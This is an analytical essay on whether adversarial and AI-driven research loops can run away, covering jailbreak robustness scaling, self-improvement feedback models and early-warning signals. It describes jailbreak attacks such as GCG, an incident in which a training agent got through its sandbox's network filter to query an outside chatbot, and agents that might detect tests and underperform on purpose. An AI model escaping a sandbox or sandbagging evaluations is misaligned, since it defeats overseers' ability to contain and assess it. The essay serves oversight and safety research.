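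In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much extra compute helps the attacker and the defender. They turned Pythia language models, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection. Their main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text and repeatedly swaps them for others that push the model toward the wrong answer. More rounds of swapping use more compute.

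Each round of defender training consisted of attacking the current model, adding 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and training the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Attackers' success rate rose smoothly as they used more compute, even against models trained this way.

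Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against defenders with increasing amounts of training. At every model size, doubling the defender's compute increased the compute the attacker needed, but less than doubled it. If both sides double their compute, attacks therefore succeed more often. Suppose, for example, that the compute an attacker needs grows with the square root of the defender's compute. If both sides use 100 times as much compute, the attacker needs only ten times as much as before, so an attacker that started with just enough now has ten times what it needs.

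Larger models shifted this balance toward the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more compute than defending it. That is an extrapolation, since attackers had the advantage at every model size tested.

Defence can look harder or easier as models grow, depending on whether its compute is measured in total or as a share of pretraining compute. Canale (2026) reanalysed the Pythia data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* and found that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as model size to the power 0.60. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much compute for defensive training, or between 2.6 and 6 times given the uncertainty. Its pretraining takes about ten times as much compute, because the Pythia models all read the same amount of text. Defensive compute thus rises about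 fourfold in total but falls to less than half its previous share of pretraining compute.

Canale also proves that fits on small models can be too optimistic when the compute needed to fix different weaknesses grows at different rates. Suppose that in a small model, a common weakness takes 100 units of compute to fix and a rare one takes 1 unit. The compute for the common weakness grows with the square root of model size, and the compute for the rare one grows as size to the power 1.2. In a model 10,000 times larger, the common weakness takes 10,000 units to fix and the rare one takes about 63,000, even though the rare one would hardly have shown up in measurements on the small models.

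The compute needed to break a model also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the compute an attack uses alongside its success rate. Going from half a billion to seven billion parameters gave strong protection against GCG, which uses a lot of compute, but left models nearly as vulnerable to JailBroken, which uses little. A real attacker would choose JailBroken, so evaluators who track only the compute GCG needs could report steady progress in defence that makes no practical difference.

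None of these curves measures feedback between the two sides. GCG starts afresh on every text, so one successful attack can't make the next one easier to find. The curves show how much compute or effort progress takes when the method of attack is fixed. In a loop like GPT-Red's, where the attacker learns, progress might take a different amount, and that amount might change as the loop runs.

### How long experts need to break a model

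The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar measure, the hours its experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, which is a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the older system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes with a publicly known trick, but breaking the newer system's took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

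That is roughly a 40-fold increase. If growth were exponential, the time would be doubling about every five weeks. But two systems are too few to establish a trend, and companies differ a lot even at the same date. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies says that breaking the latest models takes about 30 minutes for some providers and about five hours for others. The choice of which companies to compare can therefore create or hide a tenfold change.

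The rise in expert time also doesn't show that defence is feeding on itself. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. In data from a public competition, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. If a company put 40 times as much work into its safeguards and they took 40 times as long to break, each hour of defensive work would have provided the same protection as before. Ruling this out would require comparing attackers' hours with defenders' hours, which companies rarely publish.

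Expert attackers also learn from each system they break and get better software, so seven hours of work in one year may accomplish more than seven hours the year before. Having the same team attack an old model again would measure this improvement. In automated tests, AISI has shown that raising the limit on an agent's compute changes its measured capability and even how fast frontier models appear to improve. To compare successive checkpoints, evaluators need to give each the same compute limit.

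### Richardson's arms race

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson worked out between the world wars when an arms race feeds on itself. In his model, two rivals each have a level of armament, which changes every year as follows:

change in A's level = A's reaction rate × B's level − A's fatigue rate × A's level + A's grievance

change in B's level = B's reaction rate × A's level − B's fatigue rate × B's level + B's grievance

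The reaction rate is how strongly a country responds to its rival's weapons. The fatigue rate is how strongly the burden of its own weapons slows its arming. The grievance is a constant push to arm that doesn't depend on the rival. The race is unstable when the product of the two reaction rates exceeds the product of the two fatigue rates.

If B's level stayed fixed and there were no grievances, A would settle at B's level times A's reaction rate divided by A's fatigue rate. B would then respond to A in the same way. One round trip therefore multiplies B's original level by the product of the two reaction rates divided by the product of the two fatigue rates. If that ratio is above 1, B's level is higher after each round trip than before it.

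Suppose both countries start with no weapons and have a fatigue rate of 0.5 and a grievance of 10. With reaction rates of 0.3, the products are 0.09 and 0.25, so the race is stable. With reaction rates of 0.6, they are 0.36 and 0.25, so it is unstable. The two countries are identical, so one column is enough for both:

| Year | Level with reaction rates of 0.3 | Level with reaction rates of 0.6 |
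|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 |
| 3 | 24 | 33 |
| 5 | 34 | 61 |
| 10 | 45 | 159 |
| 20 | 49 | 573 |

The stable race levels off at 50. In the unstable one, each year's increase is 10% larger than the last. After two years, the two races still look much alike.

One country reacting strongly isn't enough to destabilise the race. If A's reaction rate is 0.9 and B's is 0.2, the product is 0.18, and the race still settles.

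Richardson tested his equations on the military budgets of Europe's rival alliances before the First World War. Budgets measure total resources, so runaway growth in them could leave neither side more likely to win. To apply the equations to an adversarial training loop, an evaluator would need to replace budgets with strength against frozen opponents. The reaction rate would then be how much a stronger opponent speeds up a side's learning, and fatigue would be the growing difficulty of improving further.

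### AI research that improves AI

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when AI systems that help develop their successors would produce self-amplifying progress. This loop differs from an adversarial one because its feedback runs through the research process and doesn't require competition. But the paper gives a more precise criterion for self-amplification than a rising curve.

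Before asking whether gains are growing, one has to choose a unit. If the cost of a task falls from $100 to $50 and then to $25, the savings shrink from $50 to $25, although the cost halved both times. Burtsev therefore defines capability on a logarithmic scale, as the average over a fixed set of tasks of

ln(cost of the task at the start / cost of the task now)

with the required quality and the prices of resources also held fixed. Each halving of costs adds 0.69. This is the trend in the cost of a fixed result, turned into a scale on which equal percentage savings count equally.

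Three quantities then determine whether a small gain grows or fades:

- The *recursive gain* is how much a more capable AI could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- The *operational closure* is the share of that gain that survives testing, integration and deployment and reaches the next generation of systems.
- The *frontier hardness* is how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

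The reproduction number combines them:

reproduction number = recursive gain × operational closure / frontier hardness

Suppose that cutting costs by 1% could raise research productivity by 3%, but only half of that gain is realized, so feedback adds 1.5%. If the same step makes the next improvement 2% harder, the reproduction number is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Research then goes about 0.5% slower after the step than before it, even though AI is helping. If 80% of the gain were realized, the reproduction number would be 1.2, and every step would speed up the next.

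Operational closure doesn't require removing people from the process. A lab where humans quickly check and merge AI-written code could have higher closure than an autonomous system whose code keeps failing its tests.

### Two sides that amplify each other

Burtsev extends the model to several labs that learn from each other. Each lab has an *own-side term*, its reproduction number in isolation, and a *cross term* for each other lab, which is the feedback it receives from that lab's improvements divided by its own frontier hardness. The joint reproduction number is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these terms. It is the factor by which a small gain grows in the long run as it passes back and forth between labs.

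Suppose an attacker and a defender both have own-side terms of 0.5. The attacker's gains pass to the defender with a cross term of 0.6, and the defender's gains pass to the attacker with a cross term of 0.45. When the own-side terms are equal, the joint number is

0.5 + √(0.45 × 0.6) ≈ 1.02

The pair amplifies, although neither side would do so alone. Treating each term as the share of a gain that carries over to the next round, an extra gain of 1 for the attacker develops like this:

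| Round | Attacker's gain | Defender's gain | Attacker's gain without cross terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.001 |

After the first few rounds, both gains grow by about 2% a round, so they double in about 36 rounds. If the cross term were 0.40 instead of 0.45, the joint number would be 0.99 and the gains would slowly fade. An evaluator would have to measure these terms very accurately to tell the two cases apart.

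When both own-side terms are below 1, the pair amplifies if the product of the cross terms exceeds the product of the shortfalls, where each shortfall is 1 minus an own-side term. Here the cross terms give 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 and the shortfalls give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the pair amplifies. Richardson's condition has the same form, with the cross terms as reaction rates and the shortfalls as fatigue rates.

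Burtsev's model applies to attackers and defenders only by analogy. Labs that exchange improvements help each other directly, and the model assumes no cross term is negative. A defender's improvement makes an attacker's current methods less effective, and it helps the attacker only if the attacker learns from the harder problem. If the defender becomes so strong that the loop disengages, the cross term falls to zero. A realistic model would need cross terms that depend on how evenly the two sides are matched.

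The cross terms can at least be measured in principle. An evaluator could copy a run partway through, give the attacker extra training in one copy, and then continue both copies with the same compute. Testing both defenders against a set of frozen attackers would show how much the attacker's extra training helped the defender. Reversing the roles would measure the other cross term, which is how much extra training for the defender helps the attacker. This is one half of the flywheel that Wallace and colleagues expect, and it has not been tested.

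### Fast growth without feedback, and feedback without fast growth

In Burtsev's basic model, more researchers or more compute speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. They make improvements arrive faster but also use up the easy ones faster, and the two effects cancel in the ratio.

Fast growth alone therefore doesn't show that a loop is running away. If a project gains 100 points in its first year and each year's gain is 10% smaller than the last, its total never passes 1,000 points. A loop can also be running away while its progress still looks ordinary. If a second project gains 10 points in its first year and each year's gain is 10% larger than the last, its annual gain doesn't overtake the first project's until year 13.

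Burtsev's scenarios for several labs also show how the side that puts in more research effort can have the weaker feedback. Three labs that shared improvements freely, each with a number below 1 and 20% less effort than the reference case, went from 50% to 80% of the way to the frontier in 2.8 years. Three rival blocs with 20% more effort than the reference case and weaker exchange took nearly 4.5 years. These times depend on assumed settings.

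The time an improvement takes to reach the next system also limits amplification. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of half a year, a small head start can grow by at most about 44% a year, however much research the lab does, unless the delay shrinks or the reproduction number rises.

Feedback can also make a large difference without causing runaway growth. Burtsev simulated a research field with a fixed limit, varying only how much AI helps. The years below again follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. The highest reproduction numbers follow from the same settings.

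| Recursive gain | Highest reproduction number | Years to get halfway to the limit | Years to get 80% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a recursive gain of 0.5, each improvement makes the next one slower, but AI still shortens the time to reach the 80% mark by 22 years.

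A finite limit ends every runaway in this model. Frontier hardness is 2 divided by the fraction of the distance to the limit that remains, so it rises from 2 at the start to 4 at 50%, 10 at 80% and 20 at 90%. Hardness grows without bound but the feedback does not, so the reproduction number must eventually fall below 1. Even with a recursive gain of 15, this happens about 87% of the way to the limit. The progress made by then is not lost, and in that scenario it is nearly all the progress available. A breakthrough that moves the limit outward can start another period of amplification.

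An adversarial training loop can have a real limit, such as perfect play in a small game. It can also appear to reach a limit because the baseline used to measure it has saturated, even though the escalation is still feeding on itself.

### Is AI research already self-sustaining?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to put numbers on a similar condition. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which make research more productive, which leads to better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three responses exceeds 1:

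return to research × research effort added per unit of capability × capability added by better algorithms

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The middle term therefore has to be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

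Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the staff's figure very likely too high, so the true value may be lower. They conclude that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining but was strengthening.

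The second half of that conclusion matters because 9% is an average. If the whole fourfold increase had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19%, well above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With the other inputs unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% average. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold since AI agents took over much of the coding, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is more useful for showing which quantities labs should publish than for settling the question.

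Even feedback above the threshold could be temporary. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that each take 50 units of effort, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the effort for that part reduces the total from 100 to 75, and cutting it to almost nothing reduces the total to about 50. Progress then stops until AI can also improve the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts".

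They also describe a loop in which a more capable model earns more revenue, which its developer spends on more compute. Rising total spending is then part of the feedback. A test with a fixed budget would not detect this feedback, but it would still show whether better algorithms alone could sustain the acceleration.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the AI lab Anthropic between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

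In the AI Futures Project's forecast *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same figure. In one version of the forecast, they also assume the factor was 1.2 in May 2026. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

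The factor of 1.7 is uncertain. Lorica notes that the underlying estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, where AI may help more than on other tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

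Even an exact figure of 1.7 would describe how fast research is going, not whether each gain leads to a larger one. The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy has the same problem. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI and not extra compute as the plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The requirement about cause separates AI's contribution from progress bought with more compute, but a lab could meet the threshold with a reproduction number below 1. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", and the reproduction number measures whether it does.

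The rise in AI's contribution from 1.2 to 1.7 within six months is more relevant than either figure alone, and it fits the view that the feedback is strengthening. It doesn't prove that the feedback sustains itself, because labs have also been adding staff and compute and giving AI agents a larger share of the work. The rise is also consistent with the estimate of 9% per point, which averages over a period that ended months earlier. The feedback may have passed the threshold since then, or it may still be below the threshold but producing a large speed-up, as in Burtsev's scenario with a gain of 0.5. A lab could narrow this down by giving teams successive models, holding their staff and compute fixed, and measuring how much each new model adds to their research output.

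## Which signals could warn early that a loop is running away?

Nobody has validated a warning signal on a real runaway, because the adversarial training loops with published measurements have escalated at a falling rate, cycled or stalled. The evidence for each signal comes from theory, worked examples and experience in other fields, mainly ecology. On that evidence, the best candidate is a rise in the strength gained per unit of compute, but it would probably become visible only after the runaway had started.

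### What a useful warning needs

A warning helps only if its lead time, the interval between the signal and the event, is longer than the response time. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident that gives some idea of response times. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training got through a gap in its sandbox's network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff took roughly two and a half hours from the alert to shut it down manually.

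OpenAI can now stop a job much faster. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a November 2026 description of its central system for halting jobs, model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops if the system itself goes down. But when a loop may be running away, reaching that decision could take days, because evaluators first have to test the newest checkpoints, rule out mistakes and persuade someone to stop an expensive run.

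False alarms matter because runaways are presumably rare. Suppose one loop in a hundred runs away, and a signal detects 90% of runaways but also goes off in 5% of ordinary loops. Among 1,000 loops, it would give 9 correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its warnings would be correct. Checking each loop repeatedly makes this worse, since every check is another chance of a false alarm.

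The reading also has to come from a measure other than the loop's own score. That score can stay at 50% while both sides advance rapidly, and the defender in CoER lost reward while it was becoming harder to attack.

### What each signal shows in each regime

For exploitability, the table assumes that evaluators train a fresh attacker against each checkpoint with the same method and budget.

| Signal | Ordinary escalation | Cycling | Convergence | Disengagement | Running away |
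|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored rating | Rises | Moves up and down around one level | Levels off | Stops rising, may drift | Rises by more each round |
| Cross-play matrix | Newer checkpoints beat older ones | Newer checkpoints lose to some older ones | Neighbouring checkpoints get nearly the same results | Newest pairings are close to 0% or 100% | The margin over a checkpoint ten rounds older keeps growing |
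| Nontransitivity | Usually small | Large, if the sample covers the cycle | Shrinks in absolute size | Hard to measure, because results are so one-sided | Usually small |
| Exploitability | Falls, or stays flat if new strategies keep appearing | High for the current agent, often lower for the average agent | Levels off, not always at zero | Stops changing, and can be high even for the winner | No distinctive pattern |
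| Strength gained per GPU-hour | Steady or falling | About zero over a full cycle | Falls toward zero | Drops to about zero | Rises |

When a loop goes from ordinary escalation to running away, three of the signals change: the anchored rating, the cross-play matrix and the strength gained per GPU-hour. Each change is a matter of degree and takes several rounds to distinguish from noise.

An anchored rating takes only a few hundred games per checkpoint. It can't warn of a runaway before it starts, but if the loop is slow, it can show acceleration early enough to be useful. Its main source of error is a saturated baseline, which makes a runaway look like convergence.

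A cross-play matrix takes more compute, but adding a new attacker and a new defender to a 20-by-20 matrix takes a manageable 41 pairings. The matrix warns about as early as the anchored rating and is most useful for checking that a rise in the rating isn't part of a long cycle. It can mislead mainly because all the opponents come from one run and may share a weakness.

Measuring nontransitivity takes almost no extra computation once the matrix exists. It might also give the earliest warning of the five signals, because cycling could fade before steady escalation begins. But cycling can also fall for several other reasons, and noise among nearly equal checkpoints produces false cycles.

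Exploitability is the signal that takes the most compute to measure. The least compute-intensive successful attack on a defended version of KataGo used about 5% of the defender's compute, so ten attacks of that size could use half as much compute as the run itself. A weak attacker can also make the agent look safe. Exploitability is much better suited to deciding whether to release an agent than to detecting a runaway loop.

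Resource trends are easy to track because developers already log compute, but they need to be read alongside an anchored rating. The main error is to mistake a growing budget for feedback. If the budget stays fixed, a rise in strength gained per GPU-hour matches the definition of running away more closely than the other signals do.

### When cycling fades

Less cycling can mean that a loop is settling down. As the changes from round to round shrink, checkpoints become more alike and no longer counter each other. Win rates between neighbouring checkpoints move toward 50%, and the anchored rating levels off.

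The same fall can also mark the start of steady escalation. Under the spinning-top hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues, fewer strategies counter each other once a loop improves past middling strength, so each gain is more likely to add to the last. The checkpoints then keep changing, newer ones beat nearly all older ones, and the anchored rating keeps rising.

This second case can produce a false alarm. Suppose two of every three rounds in a cycling loop only restore skills the agents had lost, and the third adds 10 rating points. The loop gains 3.3 points a round on average. If the cycling stops and every round adds 10 points, the rate of progress triples, even though earlier gains aren't making later ones larger. A curve fitted across the change will show acceleration, although the loop has only moved from one constant rate to another. A few more rounds would distinguish this from a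 runaway loop, because the rate doesn't keep rising after a one-off speed-up.

Cycling can also fade because developers have added old opponents to the training pool, or because one side has lost its variety, which can go unnoticed. A falling cycle count is therefore a reason to check the anchored rating and recent training changes, but it is not a warning by itself.

### Why the onset is hard to see

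In the model of AI research that Burtsev uses, a reproduction number above 1 means that small gains amplify. Crossing that line produces no jump. Near it, a small disturbance, such as a lucky discovery that puts the system slightly ahead of its expected course, grows at about this rate:

growth rate ≈ damping rate × (reproduction number − 1) / (1 + damping rate × reproduction number × delay)

The damping rate is how quickly the disturbance would fade without feedback, because further progress gets harder. It equals the speed of progress times the frontier hardness. The delay is the time an improvement takes to feed back into further research. With a damping rate of 1 a year and a delay of half a year, the exact equation behind this approximation gives:

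| Reproduction number | What happens to a small disturbance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halves in 1.8 years |
| 0.8 | Halves in 4.9 years |
| 0.95 | Halves in about 21 years |
| 1.05 | Doubles in about 21 years |
| 1.2 | Doubles in 5.5 years |
| 1.5 | Doubles in 2.4 years |
| 2 | Doubles in 1.3 years |

When the number is 0.95 or 1.05, the disturbance barely changes within a year, so an observer can hardly tell whether the system is above or below 1. Burtsev notes that a system that has just crossed 1 can look like ordinary acceleration. In the simulation where the number peaks at 1.06, it falls below 1 again well before the halfway mark, so the amplification starts and stops without an obvious takeoff.

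If the reproduction number rises gradually, the slow start gives evaluators time but no clear signal to act on. A jump from 0.8 to 2 after a change in the training method would leave them much less time.

The equation works in any unit of time, so a faster loop leaves less time to respond. If a training loop had a damping rate of 1 per hour, a delay of half an hour and a reproduction number of 2, a disturbance would double in 1.3 hours. It would grow almost fourfold during a response that took two and a half hours, as in the September incident, but only by about half a percent during a 35-second halt. Applying Burtsev's equation to attackers and defenders is only an analogy, but it shows that response time has to be short relative to the loop's rounds.

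### Critical slowing down

The upper half of that table suggests an early warning sign, which is that disturbances take longer to fade as the reproduction number rises toward 1. Many systems recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. The recovery time is one divided by the recovery rate, so it grows without limit as the rate falls to zero.

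Slower recovery also shows up in ordinary fluctuations. Suppose random shocks with a variance of 1 hit a system every round. If half of any disturbance carries over to the next round, the variance of the readings settles at 1.33. If 90% carries over, it settles at 5.3, because the shocks pile up. Each reading also looks more like the one before it, so the *autocorrelation* rises. An observer can therefore look for rising variance and autocorrelation without disturbing the system.

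The method has worked in at least one large field experiment. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes how researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, while monitoring a neighbouring lake as a reference. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The reference lake makes this stronger evidence than a signal found in old records. But the food web had already begun to change by then, so the signals gave less than a year's warning of the start of the change, or possibly none.

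Nobody appears to have tested critical slowing down on an adversarial training loop. The nearest test on learners, *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), looked for it in the practice records of mathematics students and found it in 88.2% of students before they disengaged. Judging the method as an alarm requires both this detection rate and how often the same signals appear in students who carry on.

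### What the method misses, and when it is wrong

Some tipping points give no such warning. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) distinguish three ways in which a system can tip without slowing down first, and each has a plausible counterpart in training:

- Random fluctuations can push a system out of a stable state. In a training loop, an agent might stumble on a strategy that it had little chance of finding.
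- Conditions can change faster than the system can follow. Developers might multiply the compute within a few rounds.
- A single large shock can move the system directly into another state. A new base model or an attack from outside the loop might do this.

In other systems, variance and autocorrelation fall before a transition instead of rising. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models in which this happens because recovery speeds up. Testing only for a rise would miss this warning, but testing for change in either direction would give more false alarms.

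*Entropy Collapse* (2025) concludes that warnings based on slowing down can't work for one class of mathematical models of self-training, in which a model trains repeatedly on its own output. It proves that the loss of variety in this class is a first-order transition, meaning an abrupt jump. But abrupt jumps don't always rule out this warning. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain that a system can still slow down if it stays in its old state until that state loses its stability. The proof also covers self-training rather than competition, and the paper treats the similar collapse in GANs as a separate process.

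False alarms are at least as much of a problem. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signals even though they have no critical transitions. Variance also rises if outside shocks become larger or measurements become less accurate. In a training loop, testing later checkpoints with fewer games would be enough to raise it.

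Common training practices could also slow a loop's recovery from disturbances, producing this warning signal even when the loop is converging. Developers often lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, as a run goes on. This slows all change, including recovery. A growing archive of old opponents has a similar effect.

Variance and autocorrelation also take many readings to estimate. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate, and seeing a trend takes several estimates. Even an increase in autocorrelation from 0.7 to 0.9 between two separate sets of 40 readings is only about one and a half standard errors. R-Zero ran for only five iterations, and the KataGo defence for only nine rounds. Logging every training step gives more readings, but readings much closer together than the recovery time mostly repeat each other.

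### Setting one side back and timing its recovery

Unlike a lake, a training loop can be copied, so an evaluator can slightly disturb a copy and time its recovery directly instead of inferring recovery from fluctuations. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend direct estimates where they are feasible, because changes in the size of random shocks affect them less than estimates inferred from fluctuations.

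An experiment on an attacker-defender loop could go like this:

1. Save the complete state of the loop, including its archive of opponents, and make two copies.
2. In one copy, replace the defender with a slightly older checkpoint. Leave the other copy unchanged.
3. Continue both copies with the same compute, tasks and settings.
4. After each round, test both defenders against the same frozen attackers and record the gap in their ratings.
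5. Measure how long the gap takes to halve, and repeat the whole experiment with different random seeds.
6. Do the same later in the run. A longer recovery would be a warning, and a gap that grew would suggest that the loop was already amplifying differences.

If the setback is 100 rating points and the earlier equation applies with weeks in place of years, the gap after four weeks would be about 21 points at a reproduction number of 0.5, 87 points at 0.95 and 114 points at 1.05. With 400 games per rating, the gap has a standard error of about 24 points. One experiment could therefore show that the reproduction number was close to 1, but not whether it was above or below 1.

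Noise hides the recovery if the setback is too small, but if the setback is too large, the weakened defender loses every game and the loop disengages. An older defender that trains against archived attacks from later rounds also relearns in days what the loop took weeks to discover, which makes its recovery look faster than it should. Removing those attacks from the disturbed copy fixes this, but then the two copies differ in more than the setback.

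Freezing one side for a few rounds and then timing how quickly it catches up avoids reintroducing an old agent. But the side that keeps training may specialise against its frozen opponent, as the solver in *Search Self-play* probably did.

A loop can also fail to recover without running away. If players in the number game add ten every round and someone sets them back by 100, they will stay 100 behind forever. The test would make the loop look close to running away, even if it had added ten a round since the start and would continue to do so indefinitely. So the change in recovery time over the run is more informative than a single long recovery.

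The extra copy doubles the compute during the experiment, and each repeat adds more. This is practical for small loops, but for a run on the scale of GPT-Red, developers would probably have to test a smaller version and hope that the result holds at full scale.

### Does each gain make the next one cheaper?

Burtsev considers it more informative to ask whether each improvement is becoming more effective at producing the next. In the basic model, with a fixed budget and ignoring the delay, the gains grow if and only if the reproduction number is above 1. An evaluator can therefore keep the compute per round constant, rate every checkpoint against the same frozen opponents and test whether the rating curve bends upward.

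The number of rounds this takes depends on the noise. Take the compounding loop from the earlier example, which gained 10 points in its first round and then 20% more each round than in the round before. Assume every rating has an error of 17 points, which is the error from about 400 games without draws, and that training adds no randomness.

| Rounds completed | Gain in the latest round | Upward bend, in standard errors |
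|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 points | 0.5 |
| 7 | 30 points | 1.2 |
| 8 | 36 points | 1.9 |
| 9 | 43 points | 2.7 |

So it takes about nine rounds to get reasonable evidence, and by then each round adds more than four times as much as the first did. It would take longer in a real loop, where luck in training makes some rounds better than others.

Playing more games per rating shortens the wait. With 10,000 games per rating, 25 times as many, the bend would reach 2.4 standard errors after five rounds, which is four rounds sooner. Whether the extra games are worth it depends on how long a round takes and how dangerous four more rounds might be.

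A developer can measure the compute needed for a fixed gain, such as 50 rating points over the previous reference checkpoint. If successive gains take 100, 90 and 80 GPU-hours, each gain may be reducing the compute needed for the next, but three measurements are too few to be sure. The comparison also requires a stable rating scale.

For AI research as a whole, the inputs change constantly, and outsiders can't see most of them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the biggest gaps in the data are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the labs, how labs divide their research spending among people, data and compute, and how much of the technical progress comes from AI. Labs could publish these figures regularly. Without them, outsiders can see that progress is accelerating but not whether it would keep accelerating on a fixed budget.

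### What could defeat all of these signals

A saturated baseline affects nearly every measurement above. It flattens the rating and makes the gain per GPU-hour appear to fall to zero. It also makes a set-back agent seem to recover at once, because both copies win every game.

The baseline may also cover too narrow a skill. In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% close their loop on something a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. They argue that gains in such loops show only benchmark-bound capability. On six pairs of benchmarks, scores for practical work in a field were 35 to 83 points below scores for recalling its content. A loop could therefore run away on checkable tasks without a comparable gain elsewhere. It could also speed up in a skill that no automatic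 test measures, and missing that would be the more worrying error.

New strategies can appear without any build-up, as the ring and gift attacks on KataGo did. Trends in past results cannot predict when someone will find one. Regular searches with fresh attackers improve the odds of finding it first.

Agents may also do worse in tests than they could, because the test gives them too few tools or attempts, or because they detect the test and hold back. An agent that started to hold back as it grew stronger would make escalation look like convergence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the precaution of running evaluations in a way that doesn't underestimate a model's full capabilities.

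CoER's schedule mixes saved opponents into ordinary training, so an agent loses reward if it does badly against them. As a further check, evaluators could test the agent separately against the same opponents and compare the results. A much worse result in the separate test would mean that something was wrong with the test or with the agent's behaviour in it. The check fails if the agent also holds back in training, although the loss of reward should discourage that.

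### Should a warning trigger action automatically?

Some AI companies already tie action to thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" level of capability, even if the company does not plan to release it. METR's list of common elements also includes commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before suitable protections are in place.

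These thresholds are based on how capable a model is, not on whether its gains lead to further gains. A loop can run away while far below them or cross them while slowing down. That isn't necessarily a flaw, since the harm a model can do depends mainly on its capability. The purpose of a threshold for acceleration would instead be to ensure that safeguards are ready before the capability arrives.

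The main reason to decide in advance what counts as a warning is speed. If people start discussing this only after a signal appears, the discussion may take longer than the lead time. They will also be under pressure to explain the signal away, because stopping is expensive. Statistical evidence of acceleration arrives late, so waiting for certainty means acting after several rounds of growing gains.

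The argument against a threshold is that no one knows where to set it. The false-alarm rates are unknown, and the result depends on choices the developer makes, such as the baseline and the length of a round. A developer who wanted to keep training could choose a baseline that saturates. Frequent false alarms would also teach staff to ignore real ones.

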